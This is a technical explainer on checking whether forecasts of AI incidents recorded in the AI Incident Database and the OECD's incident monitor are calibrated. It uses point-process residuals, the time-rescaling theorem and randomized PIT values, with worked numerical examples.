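# Testing the calibration of AI incident forecasts with point process residuals

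## What an incident forecast predicts and what counts as calibrated

A forecast of AI incidents gives probabilities for how many harmful events involving AI systems a database will record over some period, or for when the next one will occur. The forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes happen, so that outcomes given a 20% chance occur about one time in five. Checking this requires a dated record of incidents, a forecast precise enough to test, and a rule for comparing the two. Point process theory, the branch of probability that deals with events scattered over time, provides such a rule. It converts each recorded incident into a number called a residual, and the residuals must follow a known distribution if the forecast was right.

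Nobody has a complete list of the harm that AI systems do, so forecasters predict something they can later check, the number of incidents recorded in a database. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw incident count mixes at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use AI systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. A forecast of 400 recorded incidents can therefore come true because newspapers took more interest, even if AI systems did no more harm than before.

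### What the two main databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, is a public archive with human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. They exclude a case if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event is a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and stops.

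Volunteers submit cases to the AIID, mostly as news articles. Several reports can document one incident, and a later lawsuit or recall is normally added to the existing record instead of opening a new one. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, and 4,932 of the submissions came from 123 named contributors. The pace of new entries therefore depends on the habits of a fairly small group of people.

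The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard". A near miss can therefore be an incident in the AIID but a hazard in AIM, so anyone comparing counts from the two has to decide whether to include AIM's hazards.

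AIM starts from a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They classify first from a summary of the event and then article by article, and the most common label is used. Another model compares each new case with the closest existing entries and merges those that match. The pipeline covers events from one to four days back, and the OECD warns that an article appearing after that window is likely to become a separate event.

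Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained. AIM's overall pace is also uncertain, because the OECD gives about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. The higher figure looks closer for 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries around the middle of the year, and AIM listed about 19,565 in early December, though re-annotation of older entries may account for part of the growth.

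### Three clocks

Every recorded incident has at least three dates. Suppose a hospital's AI system harms a patient on 3 March, a newspaper first reports it on 20 May, and an editor enters it in a database on 2 June. This incident counts toward a forecast of "incidents in the first quarter" if incidents are dated by when the harm occurred, but not if they are dated by first report or database entry.

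The incident dates in an AIID download mostly follow the harm clock, but some are report dates. Under Atherton and McGregor's order of preference, editors use the date of the harmful event, then the first harm in an ongoing episode, then the earliest identifiable event in a connected series. If editors can't establish any of these, they use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the main source. The incident date is separate from the date on which an editor created the record.

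AIM's methodology gives no rule for dating entries, but the entries suggest that the dates reflect news coverage. One OECD entry, dated 1 December 2026, concerns personal data in South Korean parole records that could be exposed with AI tools or simple copying for over a year. The AIID's rules would date the same case to the start of the exposure. Another OECD entry, dated 2 December, concerns Anthropic's use of pirated books to train its Claude model, which had already led to a $1.5 billion settlement.

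The choice of clock decides when a count is final. June's count on the entry clock is final after 30 June, but March's count on the harm clock keeps growing for as long as people keep discovering incidents from that month. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that the AIID recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, with a footnote that totals for past years continue to change. The gap between an event and its entry is the reporting delay, and the state of a database on a particular date is a data vintage. To be testable, a forecast has to name its database, its clock and the vintage that will be used to score it. The harder case, in which the delay or the chance of being reported changes, comes later.

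### Three forms of forecast

The AIID lists 362 incidents for 2025, an average of 0.99 a day. A forecaster who expects incidents in 2026 to arrive at the same steady rate, independently of one another, can express that belief in three ways.

One form of forecast is a distribution for a count. For any week, the belief implies a Poisson distribution with mean 6.9, which puts the chance of ten or more incidents at about 16%. Another form is a distribution for the waiting time to the next incident. Here it is an exponential distribution with a mean of just over one day, which gives a 63% chance of an incident within 24 hours. The last form is a conditional intensity, which is the incident rate at each moment given everything known so far. In this example it stays at 0.99 a day whatever has happened before.

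These forms carry different amounts of information. A full specification of the intensity, for every moment and every possible past, determines the other two. A distribution for the yearly total does not specify how the incidents are spread over the year. A single number, such as "400 incidents next year", cannot be checked for calibration unless probabilities are attached to it.

### Point processes

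A point process is a random set of event times. For example, a one-week record might have incidents 2, 3 and 7 days after the start. That record is one draw from the process, which could also have produced incidents after 1 and 6 days, or none. A forecast assigns probabilities to all of these possibilities.

The history $H_t$ is everything the forecaster is allowed to know just before time $t$. Just before day 7 of the toy week, it contains the incidents on days 2 and 3. But if an editor didn't enter the day-3 incident in the database until day 9, a forecaster using the database on day 7 would have seen only the day-2 incident. A test that assumes the forecaster knew about both would evaluate a forecast that nobody could have made on day 7.

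The conditional intensity is the expected number of events per unit of time at a moment, given the history:

$$\lambda(t \mid H_t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{E[\text{number of events in } [t, t+\Delta) \mid H_t]}{\Delta}.$$

An intensity of 0.5 a day means a chance of about 2% that an incident arrives in the next hour. Adding the intensity up over time gives the compensator,

$$\Lambda(t) = \int_0^t \lambda(s \mid H_s)\, ds,$$

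which is the running total of events that the forecast expected. If a forecaster gives an intensity of 0.5 a day for the first four days of the toy week and 1 a day for the remaining three, the compensator reaches 2 + 3 = 5 by day 7. The record by then holds three incidents.

In a Poisson process, past events do not change the chance of future ones, though the rate may vary with the calendar. The forecast just described is a Poisson forecast because its rate doubles on day 4 regardless of what has occurred. The number of incidents in the week then has a Poisson distribution with mean 5. Three or fewer would occur about 27% of the time, so the shortfall is unremarkable. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, which is a strong assumption. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are called overdispersed.

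In a Hawkes process each event temporarily raises the intensity of further events. *Edge Selection for the Effective use of Piecewise-Constant Distributions* (2025) uses a common form in which the extra intensity decays exponentially. With a single decay rate, the formula in *Edge Selection for the Effective use of Piecewise-Constant Distributions* (2025) reduces to

$$\lambda(t \mid H_t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha \beta e^{-\beta (t - t_i)}.$$

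Here $\mu$ is the background rate, the $t_i$ are the times of past events, $\beta$ sets how fast an event's effect fades, and $\alpha$ is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. If $\mu = 0.5$ per day, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1$ per day in the toy week, the intensity just after the incident at day 3 is 1.05 per day, the sum of 0.5 from the background, 0.4 from that incident and 0.15 left over from the one at day 2. By day 7, just before the third incident, the intensity has fallen to 0.51 per day. When the branching ratio is below 1, the process settles to a long-run average rate of $\mu/(1-\alpha)$. In this example that is 0.83 per day, with 0.5 from the background and the rest from triggering.

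### Calibration and the ideal forecast

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and the frequencies with which outcomes occur. There are several ways to make that precise. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, call a forecast auto-calibrated if, on the occasions when the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. They call it ideal, relative to a stated body of information, if it is the true conditional distribution of the outcome given that information. Writing $F$ for the forecast distribution, $Y$ for the outcome and $H$ for the information, the ideal forecast is

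$$F(y) = P(Y \le y \mid H) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Every ideal forecast is auto-calibrated. Conversely, an auto-calibrated forecast is ideal relative to the information in the forecast itself, though that may be very little.

Whether a forecaster is ideal depends on the history, meaning the information the forecaster has. Suppose half of all months are quiet, with 20 recorded incidents on average, and half are busy, with 40 on average, and that the counts in each kind of month follow a Poisson distribution. A forecaster who knows which kind of month is coming, and issues a Poisson distribution with the matching mean, is ideal. A forecaster who doesn't know, and issues an equal mixture of the two distributions every month, is also ideal. The second forecaster's predictions are much vaguer, but they are still calibrated.

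A forecaster who issues a Poisson distribution with mean 30 every month gets the average right but understates how much the monthly count varies. The forecast puts about 95% of its probability between 20 and 41 incidents, but the actual count would fall outside that range in about 43% of months.

It takes many months to find out whether incident forecasts are calibrated. As Wilkinson and Ferro note, nobody can assess the calibration of a single forecast, since there is only one outcome to compare it with. The comparison usually uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed outcome. If the outcome lands at the forecast's 90th percentile, the PIT value is 0.9. For a calibrated forecast of a continuous quantity, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so a value near 0.9 is as likely as one near 0.5, and a single value near the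 middle is not evidence of skill.

A single outcome can still be enough to reject a forecast. The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If someone had forecast the 2025 total using a Poisson distribution with mean 233, the actual count would have been more than eight standard deviations too high. But one outcome can't show that a forecast is calibrated. A Poisson distribution with mean 350 and a much wider distribution stretching from 150 to 700 would both have been consistent with 362, even though they express very different beliefs about the total.

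More outcomes help test calibration only if they are separate. If a forecaster learns each result before predicting the next quantity, and every forecast is ideal given the earlier results, the PIT values are independent and uniform. Wilkinson and Ferro contrast this with a sequence of forecasts for the same quantity. For example, a forecaster who revises a prediction of the 2026 total every month makes twelve forecasts by December, but they all concern one outcome. Treating the twelve PIT values as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Such sequences need a different test, which Wilkinson and Ferro provide.

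Intensity forecasts are attractive because they provide more outcomes to test. A forecast of a year's incident count provides only one. An intensity forecast for the same year implies a new distribution for the next waiting time after every incident, so a year like 2025 would provide hundreds.

### The issued forecast and the model behind it

Calling an incident forecast calibrated can mean either that the forecast was right with the parameter values it had when it was issued, or that the family of models behind it fits the data for some choice of those values.

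Suppose a forecaster announced a constant intensity of 0.6 incidents a day for 2025, and the year's 362 incidents were scattered as a constant-rate Poisson process would scatter them. The issued forecast was too low, since its compensator reaches only 219 by the end of December. The constant-rate family still describes the year well, with a rate of 0.99 a day. An analyst who estimates the rate from the 2025 data and then tests the fitted model will find no error in the total, because the fitted compensator ends at 362 by construction.

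Conversely, a count forecast can pass even though the constant-rate family behind it fails. This happens when the yearly total lands in the middle of its forecast distribution but the incidents come in bursts that no constant-rate process would produce.

Anyone deciding whether to trust a forecaster's published numbers should test the forecast as issued, without re-estimating its parameters. The model family matters more when choosing a model for next year, and tests of the family must account for fitting its parameters to data.

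### A young practice

In a July 2026 review, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and find that existing work mostly looks for general patterns and causes. They note that forecasting is established practice in other safety-critical fields, including epidemiology, aviation and cybersecurity. Their list of open problems includes which of those fields' methods suit AI incidents and how a forecast could predict kinds of failure that have not occurred before.

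Some related work uses point processes. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), Hawkes models of incidents in AI agent logs predicted held-out data better than models that ignored past incidents. This kind of comparison ranks models, but the better model can still be poorly calibrated. The best residuals for checking an intensity forecast are rescaled intervals, which measure how much the compensator grows between one event and the next. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied them to forecasts of incidents in the AIID or AIM.

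## Turning incident times into residuals

Suppose a forecaster publishes an intensity on day 0 and an incident arrives on day 4. The forecast implies a distribution for the first wait, so the observed four-day wait has a PIT value. The rescaled interval is the growth in the compensator between day 0 and day 4. Statisticians developed the theory of these two residuals separately, but a one-line formula converts either into the other.

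### Twelve incidents in 100 days

A forecaster predicts 0.1 incidents a day up to day 60 and 0.2 a day from day 60 to day 100, perhaps because a popular AI product launches on day 60. This is a Poisson forecast with an expected total of 6 + 8 = 14. The database records twelve incidents, on days 4, 11, 14, 31, 38, 52, 63, 66, 70, 71, 84 and 97. The calculation treats each day number as an exact time.

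A rescaled interval is the number of days in a wait multiplied by the intensity that applied to them. The wait from day 14 to day 31 gives 17 × 0.1 = 1.7. The wait from day 52 to day 63 crosses the change in rate, so it gives 8 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. The 14-day wait just before it also gives 1.4, so the two waits are equally long in rescaled time.

| Incident on day | Wait (days) | Rescaled interval | u |
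|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 31 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.82 |
| 38 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 63 | 11 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 66 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 70 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 71 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 84 | 13 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| 97 | 13 | 2.6 | 0.93 |

Three days remain after the last incident, which leaves 0.6 on the compensator with no incident to close it.

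The last column gives the PIT value, u, of each wait. On day 84, the forecast probability of another incident within 13 days was 93%, and the next incident came 13 days later, so u is 0.93. Values near 1 mean an incident came late relative to the forecast, and values near 0 mean it came early. If incidents arrived at twice the forecast rate throughout, about three quarters of the u values would fall below 0.5.

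### Why PIT values are uniform and independent

Let $F$ be a continuous forecast distribution and $Y$ the outcome. If $Y$ really has distribution $F$, it falls below the 30th percentile of $F$ 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. So for any $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(F(Y) \le u) = P(Y \le F^{-1}(u)) = u,$$

which is what it means for $F(Y)$ to be uniform.

The outcomes in a record of incidents may depend on one another. Rosenblatt (1952), in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, dealt with this by transforming the first variable with its own distribution and each later variable with its distribution given the values of the earlier ones. However strongly the original variables depended on one another, the resulting PIT values are independent, because each has the same uniform distribution whatever the earlier outcomes were.

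Rosenblatt noted that each ordering of the variables gives a different transformation, so an experimenter might try them all and keep the one with the most convenient result. Incident times mostly avoid this problem because they have a natural order.

In forecasting, the distribution "given the earlier values" is the forecast a forecaster issues after seeing those values. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, built a general approach to statistics, which he called prequential, on forecasts of this kind. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved the result for a series of one-step-ahead forecasts. They wrote the joint density of the outcomes as a product of conditional densities and changed variables from outcomes to PIT values. Each factor becomes the true density divided by the forecast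 density, and if the forecasts are right, every factor equals 1.

Independence holds only for forecasts made one step ahead, as *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008) states. Forecasts of the wait until the next incident qualify, because each wait ends before the next begins. Monthly forecasts of the total over the next twelve months don't, because successive forecasts have eleven months in common.

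A test of PIT values should check independence as well as uniformity, but independence is easy to forget. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 days of financial returns with calm and volatile spells. They estimated the overall distribution of returns from the first 4,000 days and used it as the forecast for each remaining day. The histogram of PIT values was almost perfectly flat, but extreme PIT values tended to follow one another because the forecast didn't account for whether the market was calm or volatile. The same thing can happen with incidents if a forecaster gets the overall mix of short and long waits right but not their order.

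### The time-rescaling theorem

The corresponding result for point processes is the time-rescaling theorem. Write $t_k$ for the time of the $k$-th incident, with $t_0 = 0$, and define the rescaled interval as

$$\tau_k = \Lambda(t_k) - \Lambda(t_{k-1}) = \int_{t_{k-1}}^{t_k} \lambda(s \mid H_s)\, ds.$$

If $\lambda$ is the true conditional intensity, the $\tau_k$ are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. Equivalently, the incidents form a Poisson process with rate 1 when time is measured by the compensator instead of the calendar.

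The general theorem goes back to *Démonstration simplifiée d'un théorème de Knight* (Meyer, 1971) and *Integrability of expected increments of point processes* (Papangelou, 1972). *Statistical Models for Earthquake Occurrences and Residual Analysis for Point Processes* (Ogata, 1988) turned it into a practical check. Ogata fitted several models to Japanese earthquakes from 1885 to 1980, used the best one to rescale time, and looked for departures from a Poisson process as signs of patterns the model did not capture. Neuroscientists took up the method after *The Time-Rescaling Theorem and Its Application to Neural Spike Train Data Analysis* (Brown, Barbieri and colleagues, 2001) gave a proof that needs only elementary probability.

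A short version of the argument treats the intensity as a hazard, the term survival analysts use for the risk of death at a given age among people who have lived that long. Let $s$ be the time of the last incident, $f(t)$ the forecast density for the time of the next one, and $S(t)$ the forecast probability that none arrives between $s$ and $t$. The intensity at $t$ is the chance per unit of time of an incident at that moment, given that none has come since $s$:

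$$\lambda(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)} = -\frac{d}{dt} \ln S(t).$$

Adding this up from $s$ to $t$ gives

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_s^t \lambda(v)\, dv\right) = e^{-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the growth of the compensator since the last incident. For the 17-day wait in the example, a 10% risk once a day would leave a $0.9^{17}$ = 16.7% chance of no incident. Splitting the same risk into hourly steps gives 18.2%, and letting the steps shrink to nothing gives $e^{-1.7}$ = 18.3%.

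The PIT value of the wait is the forecast probability that the incident would have arrived by the time it did, which is $1 - S$. Therefore

$$u = 1 - e^{-\tau}, \qquad \tau = -\ln(1-u).$$

If the forecast is right, $u$ is uniform, so $\tau$ exceeds any value $c$ with probability $e^{-c}$. This means $\tau$ is exponential with mean 1. The rescaled intervals are independent because the PIT values are. An analyst can test whichever set is more convenient. Brown and colleagues converted their rescaled intervals to $u$ values to plot them against a uniform distribution.

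The hazard argument assumes that only incidents change the forecast. Real forecasters also react to news, such as the release of a new model halfway through a wait. In that case, nobody could have stated $1 - e^{-\tau}$ as a probability when the wait began. It is still uniform if the intensity was right throughout, but this requires a more general proof. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) sketches one. The number of incidents so far minus the compensator is a martingale, meaning that at every moment its expected future change is zero. When time is measured by the compensator, this difference becomes the count minus the elapsed time, and a Poisson process with rate 1 is the only counting process for which that is a martingale.

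The theorem has conditions, and some of them matter for incident data.

- *The intensity is positive.* A forecaster who gives an intensity of zero for weekends, because editors don't work then, has called a weekend incident impossible. If one occurs, the forecast is wrong and no residual is needed to see it.
- *The compensator is finite at every finite time but grows without limit.* If it levelled off at 14, say, the process would eventually stop producing incidents, and the last wait would never end.
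- *No two incidents happen at the same moment.* The AIID dates incidents by day. At the 2025 average of 0.99 a day, a steady Poisson process would put two or more incidents on about 26% of days. Entering them all at the same instant creates rescaled intervals of zero, which the theorem rules out. For a Poisson forecast with a constant rate within each day, the analyst can give same-day incidents random times, because that is how such a process would scatter them. Random times are riskier for a Hawkes forecast, since they change the intensity that follows.
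- *The intensity at each moment uses only the history before it.* Forecasts break this condition more easily than the others, and it decides which of them can be rescaled.

*Flexible Intensities Matter* describes how to simulate a point process by running the transformation in reverse. Each step draws an exponential number with mean 1, then finds the time at which the compensator has grown by that amount since the last event. In the example, a draw of 1.4 after the incident on day 52 puts the next incident on day 63. Repeating this produces whole records that are possible under the forecast, which can be used to work out how a test behaves when the forecast is right.

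The method is exact whenever the compensator can be evaluated. *Flexible Intensities Matter* (2026) recommends it for records with long quiet periods and a rate that varies enormously.

### The unfinished interval

The example ends on day 100, when the compensator has risen by 0.6 since the last incident. Dropping this remainder and testing only the twelve completed intervals biases the test. Long intervals are more likely to be cut off by the end of the record, so the completed ones tend to be too short even when the forecast is right.

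For a Poisson forecast, the size of the bias depends on the expected number of incidents, $L$. Over many records, the share of completed intervals longer than $c$ is

$$e^{-c}\left(1 - \frac{c}{L}\right)$$

instead of $e^{-c}$, because a wait of length $c$ can finish only if it starts at least $c$ before the end. With $L = 14$, about 8.4% of completed intervals have a $u$ value above 0.9, when it should be 10%. With $L = 3$ the share is only 2.3%, and the average completed interval is 0.68 instead of 1. For a year of AIID incidents, with an expected total in the hundreds, the effect is negligible.

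Wiener (2003) found in *An Adjustment to the Time-Rescaling Method* that when typical waits are about as long as the record, the missing long intervals can make a test reject a correct model. The paper proposes a correction. *Population burst propagation across interacting areas of the brain* accounts for the same bias by adjusting the residuals' expected distribution for the length of the recording.

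One simple correction for a Poisson forecast is to divide each $u$ by the largest value it could have had. The last completed wait began on day 84, and the compensator increased by 3.2 from that day to the end of the record. A longer wait would not have finished within the record, so $u$ could not exceed $1 - e^{-3.2}$ = 0.96, and the adjusted value is 0.93/0.96 = 0.97. Over many records the adjusted values are uniform, though those within one record are not exactly independent.

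The remainder also contains information. Brown and colleagues' formula for the probability of a whole record includes a factor of $e^{-0.6}$ = 0.55 for the unfinished wait, the chance of seeing no incident in the last three days. The $u$ value of that wait is unknown, but it must be above 0.45.

It is better still to avoid creating unfinished intervals. Splitting a year into twelve monthly records and dropping the remainder of each repeats the bias twelve times, whereas a continuous record has only one unfinished interval. The analyst can also decide in advance to stop at, say, the twelfth incident, which leaves no unfinished interval. Deciding this after seeing the data doesn't help, because ending the record at whichever incident came last is the same as dropping the remainder.

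### Which forecasts can be rescaled

The intensity must not use future information. If an analyst set the rate during each wait to one divided by the length of that wait, every rescaled interval would equal exactly 1, and every $u$ would equal 0.63. This rate would seem to fit the record closely, but nobody could have issued it as a forecast, because it depends on when each wait will end. A smoothed rate that averages the weeks before and after each date has the same fault to a lesser degree.

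A Hawkes forecast meets the condition only if it updates its intensity after every incident. The Hawkes forecast from the toy week has a background rate of 0.5 a day, a branching ratio of 0.4 and a decay rate of 1 per day, and the incidents occur on days 2, 3 and 7. The first rescaled interval is 1.0, all from the background. The second is 0.75, of which 0.25 comes from the incident on day 2. The third is 2.54, with 2.0 from the background and 0.54 from the two earlier incidents. The $u$ values are 0.63, 0.53 and 0.92. Without the update on day 3, the third interval would be 2.14, which is a residual for a different forecast.

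A forecast whose rates are fixed a year ahead can't respond to incidents, so it can be rescaled only as a Poisson forecast. A Poisson forecast may be a stronger claim than the forecaster meant to make. Someone who thinks incidents follow a Hawkes process might publish its average rate for each month of the coming year. Even if those averages were exactly right, the residuals would fail the test, because the incidents would come in bursts that a Poisson process with the same rates would not produce. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to publish the rule for updating the rate after incidents as well as the averages.

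Brown and colleagues saw this difference in recordings of 486 nerve impulses from a monkey's brain over 15 trials. In two models, the rate depended only on the time since a visual cue, and both models' residuals went outside the 95% bounds at the low end. In a third model, the rate also depended on the time since the last impulse, and the residuals stayed within the bounds.

A forecast's trend can differ from its conditional intensity. In *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes*, Ignatieva, Bell and Worton (2018) modelled about 1,000 small earthquakes before an eruption in Ecuador. The quakes became more frequent as the eruption approached, but they were also more evenly spaced than a Poisson process would predict. In one of their models, the waits between quakes follow a gamma distribution after time is rescaled by the rising trend. If that model is right, integrating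 the trend between quakes gives gamma-distributed intervals, and a test for exponential intervals would wrongly reject the model. Computing $u$ from the model's cumulative distribution function for each wait avoids this problem, and $\tau = -\ln(1-u)$ converts the result to an exponential residual if one is needed.

The event history also has to go back far enough to calculate the forecast rate at the start of the test period. *On Goodness of Fit Tests For Models of Neuronal Spike Trains* starts measuring time only once enough events have occurred, so a model that uses the last two events starts at the second event. Similarly, a Hawkes forecast for 2026 has to include incidents from late 2025, because their effects may not have faded by 1 January.

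When models need different amounts of history, *On Goodness of Fit Tests For Models of Neuronal Spike Trains* (2009) starts them all at the latest of their starting points so that they cover the same events.

Many incident forecasters have no formal model and revise a rate as they see fit, but their forecasts can be rescaled too. Vovk (1993), in *Forecasting Point and Continuous Processes*, considers a forecaster who names an intensity before each moment, without saying what it would have been if events had gone differently. Vovk follows Dawid's principle that a verdict should depend only on the forecasts made and the events that occurred, and treats the intensities as betting odds. The forecaster is discredited if a strategy chosen in advance would have made a great deal of money betting against them.

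Vovk proves that, under this interpretation, the number of incidents by the time the compensator reaches a chosen value $c$ behaves like a Poisson count with mean $c$. If the compensator might never reach $c$, the result still limits how surprising a high count can be. In the 100-day example, the compensator reaches 10 on day 80, when exactly ten incidents have occurred.

The compensator's final value is fixed in advance only for a Poisson forecast, like the one in the example, where it is always 14. When the intensity depends on past incidents, the final value depends on which incidents occur and when, as *Dirichlet Depths for Point Process* (2019) notes. So the correction for unfinished intervals that uses the compensator's remaining length doesn't apply directly to a Hawkes forecast, or to a forecaster who learns the rate along the way.

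### A forecaster unsure of the rate

Suppose a forecaster believes that incidents arrive independently at a constant rate $r$, but doesn't know what $r$ is. A gamma distribution for $r$, with density proportional to $r^{a-1}e^{-br}$, is a convenient way to express this uncertainty. Its mean is $a/b$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{a}/b$. With $a = 4$ and $b = 40$ days, the forecaster expects 0.1 incidents a day, give or take 0.05. Someone might be about this confident after seeing four incidents in 40 days.

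If $N(t)$ incidents occur before day $t$, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $r^{N(t)}e^{-rt}$. The result is another gamma distribution, with $a + N(t)$ in place of $a$ and $b + t$ in place of $b$. The conditional intensity is its mean:

$$\lambda(t \mid H_t) = \frac{a + N(t)}{b + t}.$$

The intensity falls between incidents and jumps after each one. By day 4 of the example it has fallen from 0.1 to 4/44 = 0.091, and the first incident raises it to 5/44 = 0.114. It jumps because the forecaster has learned that the rate is probably higher than it seemed, not because one incident causes another, as in a Hawkes process.

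For a first wait of $x$ days, the compensator grows by

$$\tau = \int_0^x \frac{a}{b+s}\, ds = a \ln\frac{b+x}{b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = 1 - \left(\frac{b}{b+x}\right)^a.$$

The first wait of 4 days gives $\tau$ = 0.38 and $u$ = 0.32, close to the 0.33 that a forecaster certain of a rate of 0.1 a day would get. The two forecasters differ more over long waits. The certain one gives a 1.8% chance to a first wait of more than 40 days, while the uncertain one gives 6.3% because it allows for a lower rate.

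For later waits, $a$ increases by one after each incident and each wait starts at the previous incident, so $\tau_k = (a + k - 1)\ln\frac{b + t_k}{b + t_{k-1}}$. The same twelve incidents give the following residuals.

| Incident on day | Intensity just before | Rescaled interval | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.098 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0.111 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 31 | 0.099 | 1.92 | 0.85 |
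| 38 | 0.103 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 52 | 0.098 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 63 | 0.097 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 66 | 0.104 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 70 | 0.109 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 71 | 0.117 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 84 | 0.113 | 1.55 | 0.79 |
| 97 | 0.109 | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The compensator grows by another 0.35 between the last incident and day 100, reaching 11.0. The forecaster who predicted a doubling on day 60 expected 14 incidents, and the record has 12. Neither set of residuals looks unusual, so these 12 incidents give little evidence for choosing between two quite different forecasts for the period after day 60.

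Testing the uncertain forecaster with a constant intensity of 0.1 would be a mistake. If the true rate is 0.05, only one standard deviation below the forecaster's mean, the rescaled intervals average 2 however long the record runs. With the updated intensity, the first interval averages about 1.4, and the average approaches 1 as the forecaster learns. The early intervals are still long because the theorem guarantees exactly exponential residuals only when they are averaged over the forecaster's whole range of beliefs about the rate. Low rates in that range make the early intervals longer, and high rates make them shorter.

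## Scoring forecasts given as yearly counts, ranges or dates

Most AI incident forecasts predict a count for a month or a year, and databases date incidents only to the day. The theory of rescaled intervals needs some adapting because it assumes exact event times and a continuous forecast distribution. An analyst can still compute PIT values, but each outcome gives a range of values instead of one.

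Counts are difficult to test because their cumulative distribution rises in jumps. A Poisson forecast with mean 2 gives a 13.5% chance of no incidents, 40.6% of at most one and 67.7% of at most two. The plain PIT value, $F(y)$, can therefore only be 0.135, 0.406, 0.677 and so on. Its average is 0.60 rather than 0.5 even when the forecast is exactly right, because $F(y)$ is always the top of a jump. With enough data, a test for uniformity would reject every correct count forecast.

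### The randomized PIT

The usual remedy is to pick a random point inside the jump. If $y$ is the observed count and $v$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the randomized PIT is

$$u = F(y-1) + v\,\big(F(y) - F(y-1)\big), \qquad F(-1) = 0.$$

*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) credits this version to Brockwell (2007). It works because each possible count has a segment of the line from 0 to 1, and the segment's length equals the forecast probability of that count. If the forecast is right, the outcome lands in each segment with that probability, and $v$ spreads the values evenly within the segment.

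The record of twelve incidents in 100 days illustrates the case where the analyst has only counts. The forecast was 0.1 incidents a day up to day 60 and 0.2 a day afterwards, so the expected count is 2 for each of the first three 20-day periods and 4 for each of the last two.

| Days | Forecast mean | Incidents | Range of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 2 | 3 | 0.677–0.857 |
| 21–40 | 2 | 2 | 0.406–0.677 |
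| 41–60 | 2 | 1 | 0.135–0.406 |
| 61–80 | 4 | 4 | 0.433–0.629 |
| 81–100 | 4 | 2 | 0.092–0.238 |

If one of the periods with mean 2 had no incidents, u could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.135. Given the same forecast and record, one analyst might draw 0.004 and think the forecast had failed badly, while another might draw 0.13 and see nothing odd.

The ranges narrow as the expected count grows. With 0.99 incidents a day, the AIID's average for 2025, a day without incidents gives a range from 0 to 0.37. The range is at most about 0.15 wide for a weekly count and about 0.02 wide for a yearly count. An analyst who merges days into longer periods therefore gets narrower ranges but fewer PIT values, since a year has 365 daily counts and only one yearly count. Merging also hides any clustering within a period. For example, two of the incidents came on consecutive days, 70 and 71, which can't be seen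 from the counts in the table.

Forecasts of rare incidents are the hardest to test. Suppose a forecaster expects 0.2 incidents of some type each month. A month with none gives a range from 0 to 0.82, and a year with none would happen 9% of the time even if the forecast were right.

### Averaging out the random draw

Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version that needs no random numbers. Instead of one point in the range, each outcome contributes a small uniform distribution over all of it. For the $i$-th outcome $y_i$ with forecast $F_i$, the cumulative form of that contribution is

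$$G_i(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & u \le F_i(y_i - 1) \\[4pt] \dfrac{u - F_i(y_i-1)}{F_i(y_i) - F_i(y_i-1)} & F_i(y_i-1) < u < F_i(y_i) \\[8pt] 1 & u \ge F_i(y_i). \end{cases}$$

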